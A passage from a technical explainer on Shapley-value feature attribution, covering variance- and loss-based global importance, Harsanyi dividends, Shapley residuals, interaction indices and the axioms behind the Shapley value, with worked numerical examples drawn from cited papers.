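The solution is to replace v with the game w, where w(S) is the variance that becomes unexplained when the features in S are removed and the others are kept. The two games have the same Shapley values, because removing features in one order reverses the steps of adding them in the opposite order. Their proportional values generally differ. Dividing w by the total variance and then taking its proportional values gives the proportional marginal effects (PME).

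In the example, removing x1 leaves 0.36 unexplained, removing x2 leaves 0, and removing both leaves 1. The surplus is 1 − 0.36 − 0 = 0.64, and x1 gets all of it because x1 accounts for all of the individual losses. The effects are therefore 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, for any correlation that isn't perfect. In Cho and Joseph's example, x3 has a coefficient of 0.001 and a PME of 0.0000005.

With more than two features, PME averages over all orders, as the Shapley value does, but weights them unequally. The weight of an order is inversely proportional to the product of the values of w after each step. The contributions in each order add up to the full variance, so any weighted average of them does too. Efficiency is therefore no reason to choose Shapley effects over PME. Unlike the Shapley value, PME is not linear, because its weights depend on the game.

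PME can also hide useful information. If the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.999, x2 alone explains 99.8% of the variance, but its PME is still 0. At a correlation of exactly 1, the two features are interchangeable and each gets 1/2. The PME of x2 thus jumps from 0 to 1/2 even though the data have hardly changed, whereas the Shapley effects move smoothly towards 1/2 each.

Herin and colleagues recommend reading the two measures together. If a feature has a PME of zero and a large Shapley effect, the model doesn't need it, but it carries information about features the model does need. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) uses both measures to study estimates of the radiation dose that organs receive in CT scans.

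PME was designed for simulations, which return the same output for the same input. Real outcomes are noisy, and the noise can make an irrelevant feature appear to have a small effect. Cho and Joseph therefore first select the features that appear to matter and then calculate PME for those alone, a method they call PRIME. If 5 of 100 features are selected, the second step needs 2⁵ = 32 subsets instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Their theory shows that keeping a few unnecessary features doesn't change the quantity being estimated, but dropping a necessary one can. In simulations with 5 relevant features out of 100, their selection step found exactly the right 5 more often than four competing methods.

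### Dividing the reduction in loss

The variance of a model's output indicates how much its predictions move, but not whether they are any good. Covert, Lundberg and Lee address this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). Their method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), divides the model's predictive power. Its value function is

v(S) = (average loss when predicting the mean output every time) − (average loss when using the features in S).

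The loss measures how far a prediction is from the true outcome y, for example by the squared error. To predict from only the features in S, the method averages the model's output over the other features. The SAGE values sum to the reduction in loss that the model achieves with all its features.

Suppose y = x1 + noise, but a badly trained model has learned f = x1 + 2·x2. The features x1 and x2 are independent standard normals, and x2 is unrelated to y. The model's output has a variance of 5, of which x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 4, so the Shapley effects are 0.2 for x1 and 0.8 for x2.

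With squared error as the loss, the SAGE values are 1 and −4. Using x1 reduces the error by 1 and using x2 increases it by 4, regardless of which is added first. The values sum to −3, which means the model's predictions are worse than predicting the mean every time. The Shapley effects correctly show that x2 is the main source of variation in the output, but only the SAGE values show that it makes the predictions less accurate.

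Covert and colleagues show that SAGE with squared error divides the same variance as the Shapley effects if y is the model's own output or if the model always predicts the true average of y given the features.

In practice, SAGE's algorithm fills in missing features in the interventional way. As with single predictions, this changes the shares but not the total.

SAGE can also help find data errors. Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in the test data of a model that predicts whether a bank's marketing calls will succeed. The month's SAGE value was much lower than with the correctly coded data, which pointed to the corrupted column.

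Their main experiment tested whether adding up the values of individual features gives a good estimate of a group's value. They drew thousands of random subsets of features, trained a new model on each one, and compared its performance with the sum of its features' SAGE values. The correlation was above 0.98 for a bank marketing dataset and a bicycle rental dataset, but only 0.49 for images of handwritten digits, where the 784 features are pixels that carry heavily overlapping information. SAGE had the highest correlation on three of the five datasets, though never by more than 0.002. On these datasets, how well the sums worked depended far more on the data than on the choice between SAGE and its closest rival.

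### Mean absolute SHAP values

The most common global ranking averages the absolute values of each feature's SHAP attributions over many individual predictions. If the attributions kept their signs, positive and negative values would largely cancel out, and with independent features each feature's average would be exactly zero.

However, the attributions no longer add up once their signs are removed. In the running example, the attributions at any input are x1 for the first feature and x2·x3 for each of the other two. Their mean absolute values are about 0.80, 0.64 and 0.64, which sum to 2.07, but the output's variance is 5 and its standard deviation is 2.24.

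Dividing each mean absolute value by their sum would not give percentages of the variance. The mean absolute values rank x1 first, while the Shapley effects rank it last, at 0.2 compared with 0.4 for each of the others. The rankings differ because the product x2·x3 is usually small but occasionally very large, and variance gives much more weight to large values than an average of absolute values does. Neither ranking is wrong, since the mean absolute value measures something else, which is how far a feature typically moves a prediction, in the units of the output.

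Squaring the attributions instead of taking absolute values doesn't give the total either. The mean squares are 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 3 instead of 5. The missing 2 comes from the covariance between the attributions of x2 and x3, which are always identical in this model.

The attributions' covariances with the prediction do sum to the variance of f, because the attributions for every input sum to f(x) minus a constant. In the example the covariances are 1, 2 and 2, and dividing them by 5 gives the Shapley effects. For any model, dividing the covariances by the variance of f gives the Shapley effects if the attributions use the conditional value function, because the covariance between E[f(x) | x_S] and f(x) equals the variance of E[f(x) | x_S]. A team that already has conditional attributions for a representative sample can therefore estimate Shapley effects without running the model again.

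Mean absolute SHAP values don't divide the loss either. For the badly trained model f = x1 + 2·x2, they are about 0.80 for x1 and 1.60 for x2, so the harmful feature ranks first. Covert and colleagues call the mean absolute value a heuristic use of SHAP. SAGE values can also be obtained from single cases, by averaging signed attributions of the loss rather than attributions of the prediction. In Covert and colleagues' experiments, calculating SAGE directly took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model runs than this averaging.

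### Ranking is not selecting

People often use these global rankings to decide which features to keep. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, warn that even an exact division of the right total can lead to a bad selection, because a Shapley value averages over all subsets of features, not just the good ones.

One example has three features. A model that uses the third feature scores 10, whatever else it uses. Without the third feature, a model that uses the second scores 7, and a model with only the first scores 3. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which sum to 10. All three features appear to contribute, but a model with only the third feature would also score 10.

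In another example, choosing features by their Shapley values gives the wrong subset. Feature 1 scores 0 alone, while features 2 and 3 score 7 either alone or together. Any model that combines feature 1 with at least one of the others scores 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4, so someone who keeps the two highest-ranked features gets a model that scores 7. Replacing either of them with feature 1 would raise the score to 10.

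## What happens to interactions between features?

A feature can affect a prediction by itself and through interactions with other features. Its Shapley attribution combines both effects in a single number. Shapley attributions split each interaction equally among its features, just as Shapley effects equally split the variance of an interaction.

### Harsanyi dividends

Ann would earn 60 alone and Ben would earn 20, but together they earn 100. The extra 20 exists only because both of them are there. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend of the pair, after the economist John Harsanyi. Ann's own dividend is 60 and Ben's is 20.

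In general, the dividend m(S) of a coalition S is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, starting from m(∅) = v(∅). For a single feature, this gives v({i}) − v(∅). For a pair, it gives

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅),

and for larger coalitions the signs alternate in the same way:

m(S) = Σ over all T inside S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

where T can also be S itself. The dividends contain the same information as the value function, because adding up the dividends of every coalition inside S, including S and the empty coalition, gives back v(S).

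The running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), has only two nonzero dividends, 1 for x1 and 2 for the pair {x2, x3}. The dividend of all three features together is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, because x1 doesn't interact with the other two.

Dividends can also be negative. In the OR example, the baseline is 3/4 and knowing either input raises the expected output to 1, so each input has a dividend of 1/4. The pair has a dividend of 1 − 1 − 1 + 3/4 = −1/4, because the second input adds nothing once the first is known.

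The Shapley formula takes a simple form when written with dividends:

φᵢ = Σ over all S that contain i of m(S) / |S|.

A feature gets its own dividend, half the dividend of every pair it belongs to, a third of the dividend of every triple it belongs to, and so on. The split is equal because, as with variance, each member of a coalition is equally likely to arrive last. Ann gets 60 + 20/2 = 70, x2 gets 0 + 2/2 = 1, and each input of OR gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

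Efficiency follows because the members of each coalition share its dividend in full. The attributions therefore add up to the sum of all the dividends except m(∅), and this sum equals v(N) − v(∅).

Dividends also explain why copying a column changed the attributions in the earlier example, where the model was xA·xB and xC was an exact copy of xB. The pairs {xA, xB} and {xA, xC} each have a dividend of 1, and the three features together have a dividend of −1, which corrects for counting the same product twice. So xA gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each copy gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017) discusses the same game using gloves. One player has a left glove, two players have a right glove each, and only a matching pair can be sold.

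Equal shares seem reasonable for a term like 2·x2·x3, where neither feature has any effect without the other. They are less obvious for x2²·x3. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1), Shapley values give each feature 1/2, whereas Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x2 and 1/3 to x3 because the output is twice as sensitive to x2 along its path. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) keeps the dividends but splits each one by moving the features from their old values to their new ones on a finer grid, so the shares can be unequal. The shares add up to the same total under all three methods.

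### Different models with the same attributions

A game with d features has 2^d − 1 dividends, not counting the baseline, but only d attributions. With three features, seven numbers become three, so very different models can get the same explanation. Kumar and colleagues compare the running example with the additive model x1 + x2 + x3. A pure three-way product gives the same attributions again:

| Model | Nonzero dividends at (1, 1, 1) | Attributions | Prediction if x2 rises to 2 |
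|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 + x3 | 1 for each feature | 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| x1 + 2·x2·x3 | 1 for x1, 2 for {x2, x3} | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| 3·x1·x2·x3 | 3 for {x1, x2, x3} | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |

All three models predict 3 at (1, 1, 1) and have a baseline of 0. The attributions are correct in each row, but they don't reveal which of the models produced them. (A later section covers what users wrongly infer from attributions about changing a feature.)

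When a model multiplies features, they can also get equal attributions despite having very different values. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full set has a nonzero dividend. Every feature therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. With two features, x1 = 100 and x2 = 0.01, the product is 1 and each feature gets 1/2.

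This result depends on the features averaging zero. Take the product x1·x2 at the point (3, 1). With averages of zero, each feature gets 1.5. If both features average 1 instead, the baseline is 1, knowing x1 alone raises the expected output to 3, and knowing x2 alone changes nothing. The attributions are then 2 and 0, and the interaction has disappeared. The reason becomes clear when the product is written around the new averages:

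x1·x2 = 1 + (x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1) + (x1 − 1)·(x2 − 1).

The last term is zero because x2 is at its average. How much of a prediction comes from interactions therefore depends on the value function as well as the model. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove more generally that each value function corresponds to one way of writing the model as a sum of single-feature terms and interactions, and vice versa. The only conditions are that v(N) is the prediction and that v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S.

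#### A discriminatory model with zero attributions

Interactions can also cancel a feature's own effect. Kumar and colleagues invent an admissions model with two inputs. Gender g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and the department d is either 1 or −1. The score is

f = g + d − 2·g·d,

and the applicant gets in if the score is above zero. Suppose both inputs are independent and average zero, so the baseline is 0. A woman who applies to department 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected. Gender and department each have a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −2. Half of −2 cancels each feature's own 1, so both attributions are zero.

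A man who applies to the same department scores −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and gets in. Gender alone decides the outcome in this department, but his attribution for gender is also zero, because his gender dividend of −1 cancels the +1 from half of the interaction. Gender's attribution in this model is g·(1 − d), which is zero for every applicant to department 1. An auditor who looked only at that department would see no sign of discrimination in the gender attributions. In the other department, the gender attribution is 2 for women and −2 for men, so an audit of all applicants would find the discrimination.

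### Shapley residuals

Attributions describe a game completely only if it is additive, meaning that each feature adds a fixed amount whichever coalition it joins. Game theorists call such games inessential. In these games, all dividends of two or more features are zero, and each feature's attribution is its own dividend. Kumar and colleagues propose the Shapley residual, which uses a geometric result by Stern and Tettenhorst to measure how far a game is from being additive.

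We can draw the coalitions of three features as the eight corners of a cube. Each edge joins two coalitions that differ by one feature and is labeled with that feature's marginal contribution. Together, these labels form the discrete gradient of the game. Each feature has four parallel edges, and in an additive game all four have the same label.

To find the residual of x2, we keep the marginal contributions on its own edges and put zero on all the others. We then look for a game whose differences match these numbers on every edge. Usually no such game exists, because a game's differences add up to the same total along every route from the empty coalition to the full one, by the telescoping argument. In the running example, the numbers for x2 add up to 0 if x2 becomes known before x3 and to 2 if it becomes known after. We therefore use the game whose differences are closest, measured by the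 sum of squared errors. The residual is what is left over on each edge.

In the running example, x1 doesn't affect what x2 contributes, so a square with x2 and x3 is enough to show the calculation:

| Step | Number for x2 | Closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add x2 to nothing | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Add x3 after x2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Add x3 to nothing | 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Add x2 after x3 | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |

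The first two rows are one route from the empty coalition to the full one, and the last two rows are the other. In the closest game, the values along each route add up to 1, which is the Shapley value of x2. Stern and Tettenhorst proved that this sum always equals the feature's Shapley value. They also proved that the closest game is an exact match for every feature only if the original game is additive.

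A residual of zero thus means that the feature doesn't interact with any other. In the running example, only x1 has a residual of zero. Kumar and colleagues define the residual of a group as the sum of its members' residuals. The residuals of x2 and x3 cancel on every edge, so the pair doesn't interact with anything outside it. The three attributions are all 1, so they don't show which features interact.

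Kumar and colleagues summarise each residual by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With two features, this length is half the absolute value of the pair's dividend. In the table, that absolute value is 2, so the length is 1.

The residual's meaning depends on the value function. With the interventional value function, a feature has a residual of zero if the model only adds its effect to the rest. With the conditional one, correlation in the data can also produce a residual. The earlier model f = x1 + 3·x2 has no interaction term, but if its features have a correlation of α, the pair's dividend at (1, 1) is 4 − (1 + 3α) − (3 + α) = −4α. Both residuals have a length of 2α when α is positive. A large conditional residual could therefore come from the model, the data or both.

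#### Light and time of day in an office

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on a dataset of 20,560 records about whether an office was occupied. They trained a decision tree, at most three levels deep, on 75% of the records, using only the light level and the hour. On the remaining records, the tree's area under the ROC curve was 0.991, where 1 is perfect. They calculated the interventional attributions and residuals for 1,000 test records, using 50 others as references.

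One group of records had attributions for light close to zero but large residuals. For a record with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the estimated probabilities of occupancy were:

| Known features | Probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| none | 0.24 |
| hour | 0.25 |
| light | 0.40 |
| light and hour | 0.01 |

Knowing the light level raises the probability by 0.16 if the hour is unknown, but lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is known. The attribution of light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04. Someone who saw only this number might conclude that light hardly mattered. (The paper's text gives the final prediction as 0.25, but the contributions in its diagram fit only 0.01.)

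The dividends show the cancellation. Light's dividend is 0.16 and the hour's is 0.01, but the pair's is −0.40, which is larger in magnitude than the entire change of −0.23 from baseline to prediction. The residual indicates the problem but doesn't give this breakdown.

The method needs the value of every coalition, which means about a million values for 20 features and a billion for 30. Kumar and colleagues put its practical limit in this range. They also warn that users may misinterpret residuals, just as they misinterpret Shapley values, and call for user studies.

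### Keeping the total and reporting the interactions

A more direct solution is to report interactions separately. The full list of dividends does this and adds up to the right total, but it is far too long for most models. Researchers have therefore developed interaction indices, which report interactions only up to a chosen size. Deciding how to handle the larger interactions is difficult.

The oldest of these indices, the Shapley interaction index, doesn't preserve the total. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes it as an extension of the Shapley value made mainly by removing the efficiency axiom. The index keeps each feature's Shapley value and adds scores for the pairs. In the running example, it gives 1 to each feature and another 2 to the pair {x2, x3}. These scores add up to 5 instead of 3 because the interaction is counted once in the single-feature scores and again in the pair's score.

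Three newer indices correct this:

- **The Shapley-Taylor index.** Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give every group below the maximum size its own dividend. Groups of the maximum size also absorb all larger interactions. If pairs are the maximum, a larger interaction goes to the last two of its members to arrive, averaged over all orders.
- **Faith-Shap.** Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend KernelSHAP's regression. They add a term for every pair, or for larger groups if desired, and keep the same weights. The fit must still match the empty and full coalitions exactly, which preserves the total.
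- **n-Shapley values.** Bordt and von Luxburg start from the Shapley interaction index and remove the double counting. If pairs are the maximum, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half of the scores of all pairs that contain it.

All three assign 1 to x1, 0 to x2, 0 to x3 and 2 to {x2, x3} in the running example. They agree whenever the game has no interactions larger than the maximum size.

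They can differ when there are larger interactions. Suppose a model returns 60 if four switches are all on and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero dividend is 60, for all four switches together. An explanation limited to single switches and pairs has to put this 60 somewhere:

| Index | Each of 4 switches | Each of 6 pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 15 | 20 | 180 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 10 | 60 |
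| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | 60 |
| n-Shapley | −15 | 20 | 60 |

The methods in the last three rows all satisfy efficiency, are linear, treat the switches equally and would give nothing to a fifth switch that had no effect. The four Shapley axioms therefore no longer determine a unique answer once interactions are included. Dhamdhere and colleagues restore uniqueness with an axiom that gives groups below the maximum size no share of larger interactions. Tsai and colleagues instead require the index to be the best fit to the game under some weighting of the coalitions, and prove that only Faith-Shap then satisfies all four axioms.

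#### Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap?

Tsai and colleagues argue against the Shapley-Taylor index with a game about teamwork. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two. Each person who works adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair reduces it by 0.1 because people get in each other's way. The full team earns 11 − 55 × 0.1 = 5.5. Since nobody can earn anything alone, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0. Efficiency then requires the 55 pairs to share the 5.5, so each pair gets +0.1 and appears to help, although it actually reduces the payoff. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to build the game.

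If the cost per pair rises to 0.2, the full team earns 0, and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0. But a team of five would earn 5 − 10 × 0.2 = 3. Faith-Shap still gives about 0.95 for each member and −0.191 for each pair, because its regression uses teams of every size.

The example of the four switches counts against Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values. Turning on a switch can never lower the output, yet both methods give every switch a negative score, which makes sense only together with the scores of the pairs. A Shapley-Taylor score for a group below the maximum size is simpler to interpret because it is the group's own dividend. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that scores for groups of the maximum size mix interactions of different sizes, and that raising the maximum reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer.

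A zero for a pair can also be misleading. Kumar and colleagues point out that two features may appear not to interact when a third is absent but interact when it is present. The pair's dividend is then zero but the triple's is not, so a Shapley-Taylor explanation that includes triples assigns the interaction only to the triple.

Tsai and colleagues also applied Faith-Shap to a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative from their first two sentences. One reviewer wrote "Never forgot" about a film. "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818, so scores for single words alone would not have shown why the phrase is praise. On 15-word reviews, Faith-Shap needed about 890 evaluations of the model to reach the researchers' accuracy target for pair scores, compared with 2,780 for the Shapley-Taylor index, though the two methods were estimating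 different scores.

### When single attributions are enough

Bordt and von Luxburg connect these indices to generalized additive models, or GAMs, which many researchers consider interpretable without a separate explanation. A GAM adds up one function per feature, and the functions can be nonlinear. For example, a model could add the square of income to the logarithm of age. A GAM of order 2 also includes functions of two features, and higher orders include functions of more.

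A GAM of order n is a sum of functions that each depend on at most n features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Faith-Shap and the Shapley-Taylor index, each computed for interactions of up to n features, recover these functions, measured relative to the baseline. This holds for the interventional value function even if the features are correlated, but for the conditional value function it requires independent features.

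When n is 1, n-Shapley values are ordinary Shapley values, so an ordinary SHAP explanation loses nothing if the model only adds up curved functions of single features. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model, a GAM, on census data about commuting and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings. When they plotted one feature's attributions against the feature's values, the points fell almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

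With interactions, the points scatter around a curve instead. In the running example, the attribution of x2 is x2·x3, so two inputs with the same x2 can get different attributions. SHAP users often make such plots. With the interventional value function, vertical scatter is a sign of interactions, but a lack of scatter doesn't rule them out. In the admissions model, plotting gender's attribution for department 1 alone would give a flat line at zero.

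Bordt and von Luxburg also measured the average size of the interactions in four types of model on four datasets. GAMs without interactions were fairly accurate, but on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions usually did slightly better. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples, had very large interactions but tended to be less accurate than the GAM. It is still easy to explain by showing those examples, so large interactions make a model hard to describe as a sum but not necessarily hard to explain.

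### How many terms?

The main price of reporting interactions is the length of the explanation. *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) gives the number of terms as d(d + 1)/2 for single features and pairs, and d(d² + 5)/6 if triples are included:

| Terms reported | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | 20 | 100 |
| Up to pairs | 210 | 5,050 |
| Up to triples | 1,350 | 166,750 |
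| All interactions | 1,048,575 | about 10³⁰ |

Even 210 numbers are a lot to read for one prediction. One compromise is to add up each feature's interactions separately for each group size. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows how to compute these sums from a simpler function fitted to the game. Each feature then has d numbers: its own dividend, the total for all its pairs, the total for all its triples, and so on. Dividing each number by the group size and adding the results gives the feature's Shapley value. For the rejected woman in the admissions example, gender would have 1 and −2, which explains its attribution of 1 − 2/2 = 0. Interactions of the same size can still cancel, and the sums don't show which other features are involved.

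Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. The dividend of seven features combines 128 coalition values, so if each value has an independent error of typical size 0.01, the dividend has a typical error of about 0.11. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions that contain a single interaction among several features. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely, even with up to a million samples for the value function. Using too few samples also produced spurious interactions among fewer features.

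#### Using interactions to estimate single attributions

Modelling interactions can help estimate Shapley values even if the final explanation leaves the interactions out. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) fit a formula with interaction terms to a sample of coalitions, then split each term equally among its features. They prove that this gives the exact Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition, whichever interactions the formula contains. In their experiments, adding interactions made the estimates more accurate than KernelSHAP's for the same number of coalitions. The regression needs more sampled coalitions than it has terms, so the counts in the table above also limit this method.

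In the same paper, Fumagalli and colleagues explain why KernelSHAP works better when it samples each coalition together with its complement. They prove that the paired version gives the same attributions as their method with all pairs included, even though it doesn't estimate the pair terms. Pairing therefore gave the exact answer in the running example, which has no interactions among more than two features.

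When a game has only pair interactions, a feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last. *ESENSC* (Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues, 2026) builds an attribution method on this average. The method needs only 2d + 2 coalition values for d features, or 42 for 20 features. If every feature changes the output when it arrives first or last, any difference from SHAP comes from interactions of three or more features.

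#### Finding the few interactions that matter

A language model's input can have hundreds of words as features, so even listing every pair is impractical. A 256-word review has 32,640 pairs. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid listing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter. They hide random sets of words, record the model's output, and train a set of decision trees to predict it. They then extract the largest interactions from the trees. For both film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients described the trees' predictions almost as well as the full set did.

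Butler and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the output when random sets of features were hidden. Across four datasets, their own explanations did about 15% to 25% better than a purely additive formula fitted to the same kind of data. They also cite earlier results in which SHAP values did worse on this test than predicting the average output every time. Efficiency guarantees the right total only when every feature is present, and the random inputs in this test keep about half of the features, so these results don't contradict it.

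The coefficients in ProxySPEX come from a Fourier transform, which rewrites the coalition values in a different way from dividends. *SPEX* (2025), which introduced the approach, uses the Fourier transform because it keeps small errors in the model's outputs small, whereas dividends can amplify them. The coefficients can be converted into dividends or Shapley values, but the converted values add up to the change in the fitted function between the empty and the full input. This matches the change in the model's output only if the fit is accurate for both inputs.

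## Is the Shapley value the only way to divide the total?

Many rules divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline exactly. The Shapley value is the only one that also satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom and linearity. This theorem is a common argument for SHAP, but the argument depends on accepting the axioms, and researchers dispute some of them.

### Why only one rule satisfies the axioms

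The proof breaks a game into simple pieces called unanimity games. In the unanimity game for a group A, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of A and 0 otherwise. Feys (2026), in *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*, notes that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. The weights are the Harsanyi dividends from the previous section. A prediction game also has the constant v(∅), which doesn't affect any marginal contribution.

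Take one of these pieces, the unanimity game for A multiplied by its dividend m(A). The axioms leave no choice about how to divide it:

- Features outside A never change the value, so by the null player axiom they get 0.
- The members of A are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares.
- By efficiency the shares sum to m(A), so each member gets m(A)/|A|.

Linearity makes a feature's attribution in the whole game the sum of its shares in the pieces, which is the dividend formula from the previous section. At most one rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms. The average over orders of arrival satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

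The theorem concerns rules that must work for every game. For a single game, the axioms other than linearity can allow many different attributions. In the running example, f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 at the point (1, 1, 1), they require only that x2 and x3 get the same attribution and that all three attributions sum to 3. Attributions of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 would satisfy these axioms. Linearity rules them out by constraining how the attributions for this game relate to those for other games.

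As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out, the theorem also leaves the choice of value function open, so two analysts with different value functions can each claim to have the unique answer.

A different set of axioms can single out a different rule. Feys discusses an axiom that gives a null player a fixed fraction ε of an equal share of the total, because a member of society who can't contribute may still deserve something. Together with efficiency, symmetry and linearity, this axiom leaves exactly one rule, which gives each player 1 − ε times their Shapley value plus ε times an equal share of the total. Dropping the null player axiom leaves a family of rules, with one free number for every coalition size below the full set. For explanations, though, the null player axiom is easy to defend, since a feature that the model ignores should get no credit for the prediction.

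### Young's theorem and SHAP's "consistency"

In 1985 the economist Peyton Young derived the Shapley value without assuming linearity or the null player axiom. He kept efficiency and symmetry and added strong monotonicity: if all of a player's marginal contributions are at least as large in one game as in another, the player's share must be too. According to *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023), Young emphasised that a weaker condition, marginality, is enough. It requires only that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both.

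The running example shows how marginality can replace linearity. In the additive model x1 + x2 + x3 at the same point, all three features are interchangeable, so each gets 1. Feature x1 adds 1 to every coalition in both models, so by marginality it also gets 1 in the running example. That leaves 2 for x2 and x3, which are interchangeable, so each gets 1.

Some games need a longer chain of comparisons. Pintér (2008), in *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value*, gives a game, v, in which no two players are interchangeable, and links it to two others. A single player is worth 0 in all three games, and the other values are:

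| Game | Players 1, 2 | Players 1, 3 | Players 2, 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three players are interchangeable in z, so each gets 1. Player 3 has the same marginal contributions in w as in z, so it also gets 1 in w. The remaining 3 goes to players 1 and 2, who are interchangeable in w and get 1.5 each. Player 2 has the same marginal contributions in v as in w, so it gets 1.5 in v. Similar steps determine the other two shares in v.

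Lundberg and Lee based their uniqueness theorem for SHAP on Young's. Their consistency property is strong monotonicity applied to models, and their local accuracy property is efficiency. They added missingness, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature absent from the input. They left out symmetry because they believed consistency implied it.

The Shapley value is not the only way to divide the total, as van Batenburg (2025) shows with a counterexample in the bachelor's thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. The alternative rule removes the features one at a time in a fixed order and gives each feature the resulting drop in output. The drops add up to the total, and absent features get zero. The rule is also consistent because each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it rises if all of the feature's marginal contributions rise. But if two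 interchangeable features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, the feature removed first gets 2 and the other gets 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

The theorem holds if we add symmetry back and restrict the conditions to features that are present. This doesn't change SHAP's attributions, because Shapley values are already symmetric. But Lundberg and Lee were wrong to claim that any method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in 2026, still states the theorem without symmetry.

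The formula printed in Lundberg and Lee's theorem also has incorrect weights. In van Batenburg's example, with two present features and one absent, it gives attributions that sum to 1 when they should sum to 2.

### Rivals with the same total

Ann and Ben can repair both of their failed schemes by splitting the difference equally. Paying each partner's solo earnings, 60 and 20, leaves 20 unassigned, so each gets 10 more, and Ann ends up with 70 and Ben with 30. Paying each partner what the company would lose without them, 80 and 40, exceeds the total by 20, so each gets 10 less, which again gives 70 and 30. With two players, both repaired schemes always agree with the Shapley value.

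With three or more players, the two repaired schemes can disagree. Game theorists call the one based on solo values equal surplus, and the one based on removing each player ENSC, for egalitarian nonseparable contribution. In the running example, the features are worth 1, 0 and 0 alone, which is 2 short of the total. Equal surplus divides the missing 2 equally and gives 5/3, 2/3 and 2/3. Removing each feature from the full set lowers the value by 1, 2 and 2. These drops add up to 2 more than the total, so ENSC subtracts the excess equally and gives 1/3, 4/3 and 4/3.

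The average of the two rules is 1, 1 and 1, the same as the Shapley value. The two match in every game with only three features and in any game without interactions among three or more features, but larger games with such interactions can differ. Consider the model x4 + 3·x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero. The Shapley value gives each feature 1. The average of equal surplus and ENSC gives 1.125 to each of the three interacting features and only 0.625 to x4. Since x4 adds exactly 1 to every coalition, its attribution is lower only because of the interaction among the other three features.

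Equal surplus and ENSC satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but not the null player axiom. If the running example had a fourth feature that the model ignored, equal surplus would give it 1/2 and ENSC would give it −1/2. Averaging the two methods cancels these errors in this example, but for the model 3·x1·x2·x3 the average would give an ignored fourth feature −0.375.

#### ESENSC

Hiraki and colleagues designed ESENSC to correct this fault. It averages what each feature adds when it arrives first and when it arrives last, then divides any remaining surplus or deficit equally among the features that make a difference in at least one of those positions. All other features get zero.

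This gives null features zero, but it can also give zero to a feature that the model uses. In the earlier beetle example, the output is 1 if the temperature is right and at least one of two mutations is present. A mutation adds nothing when it arrives first, because the temperature isn't right yet, or when it arrives last, because the other mutation is already there.

| Rule | Running example: x1, x2, x3 | Beetle: temperature and two mutations |
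|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Equal surplus | 5/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| ENSC | 1/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Average of equal surplus and ENSC | 1, 1, 1 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| ESENSC | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

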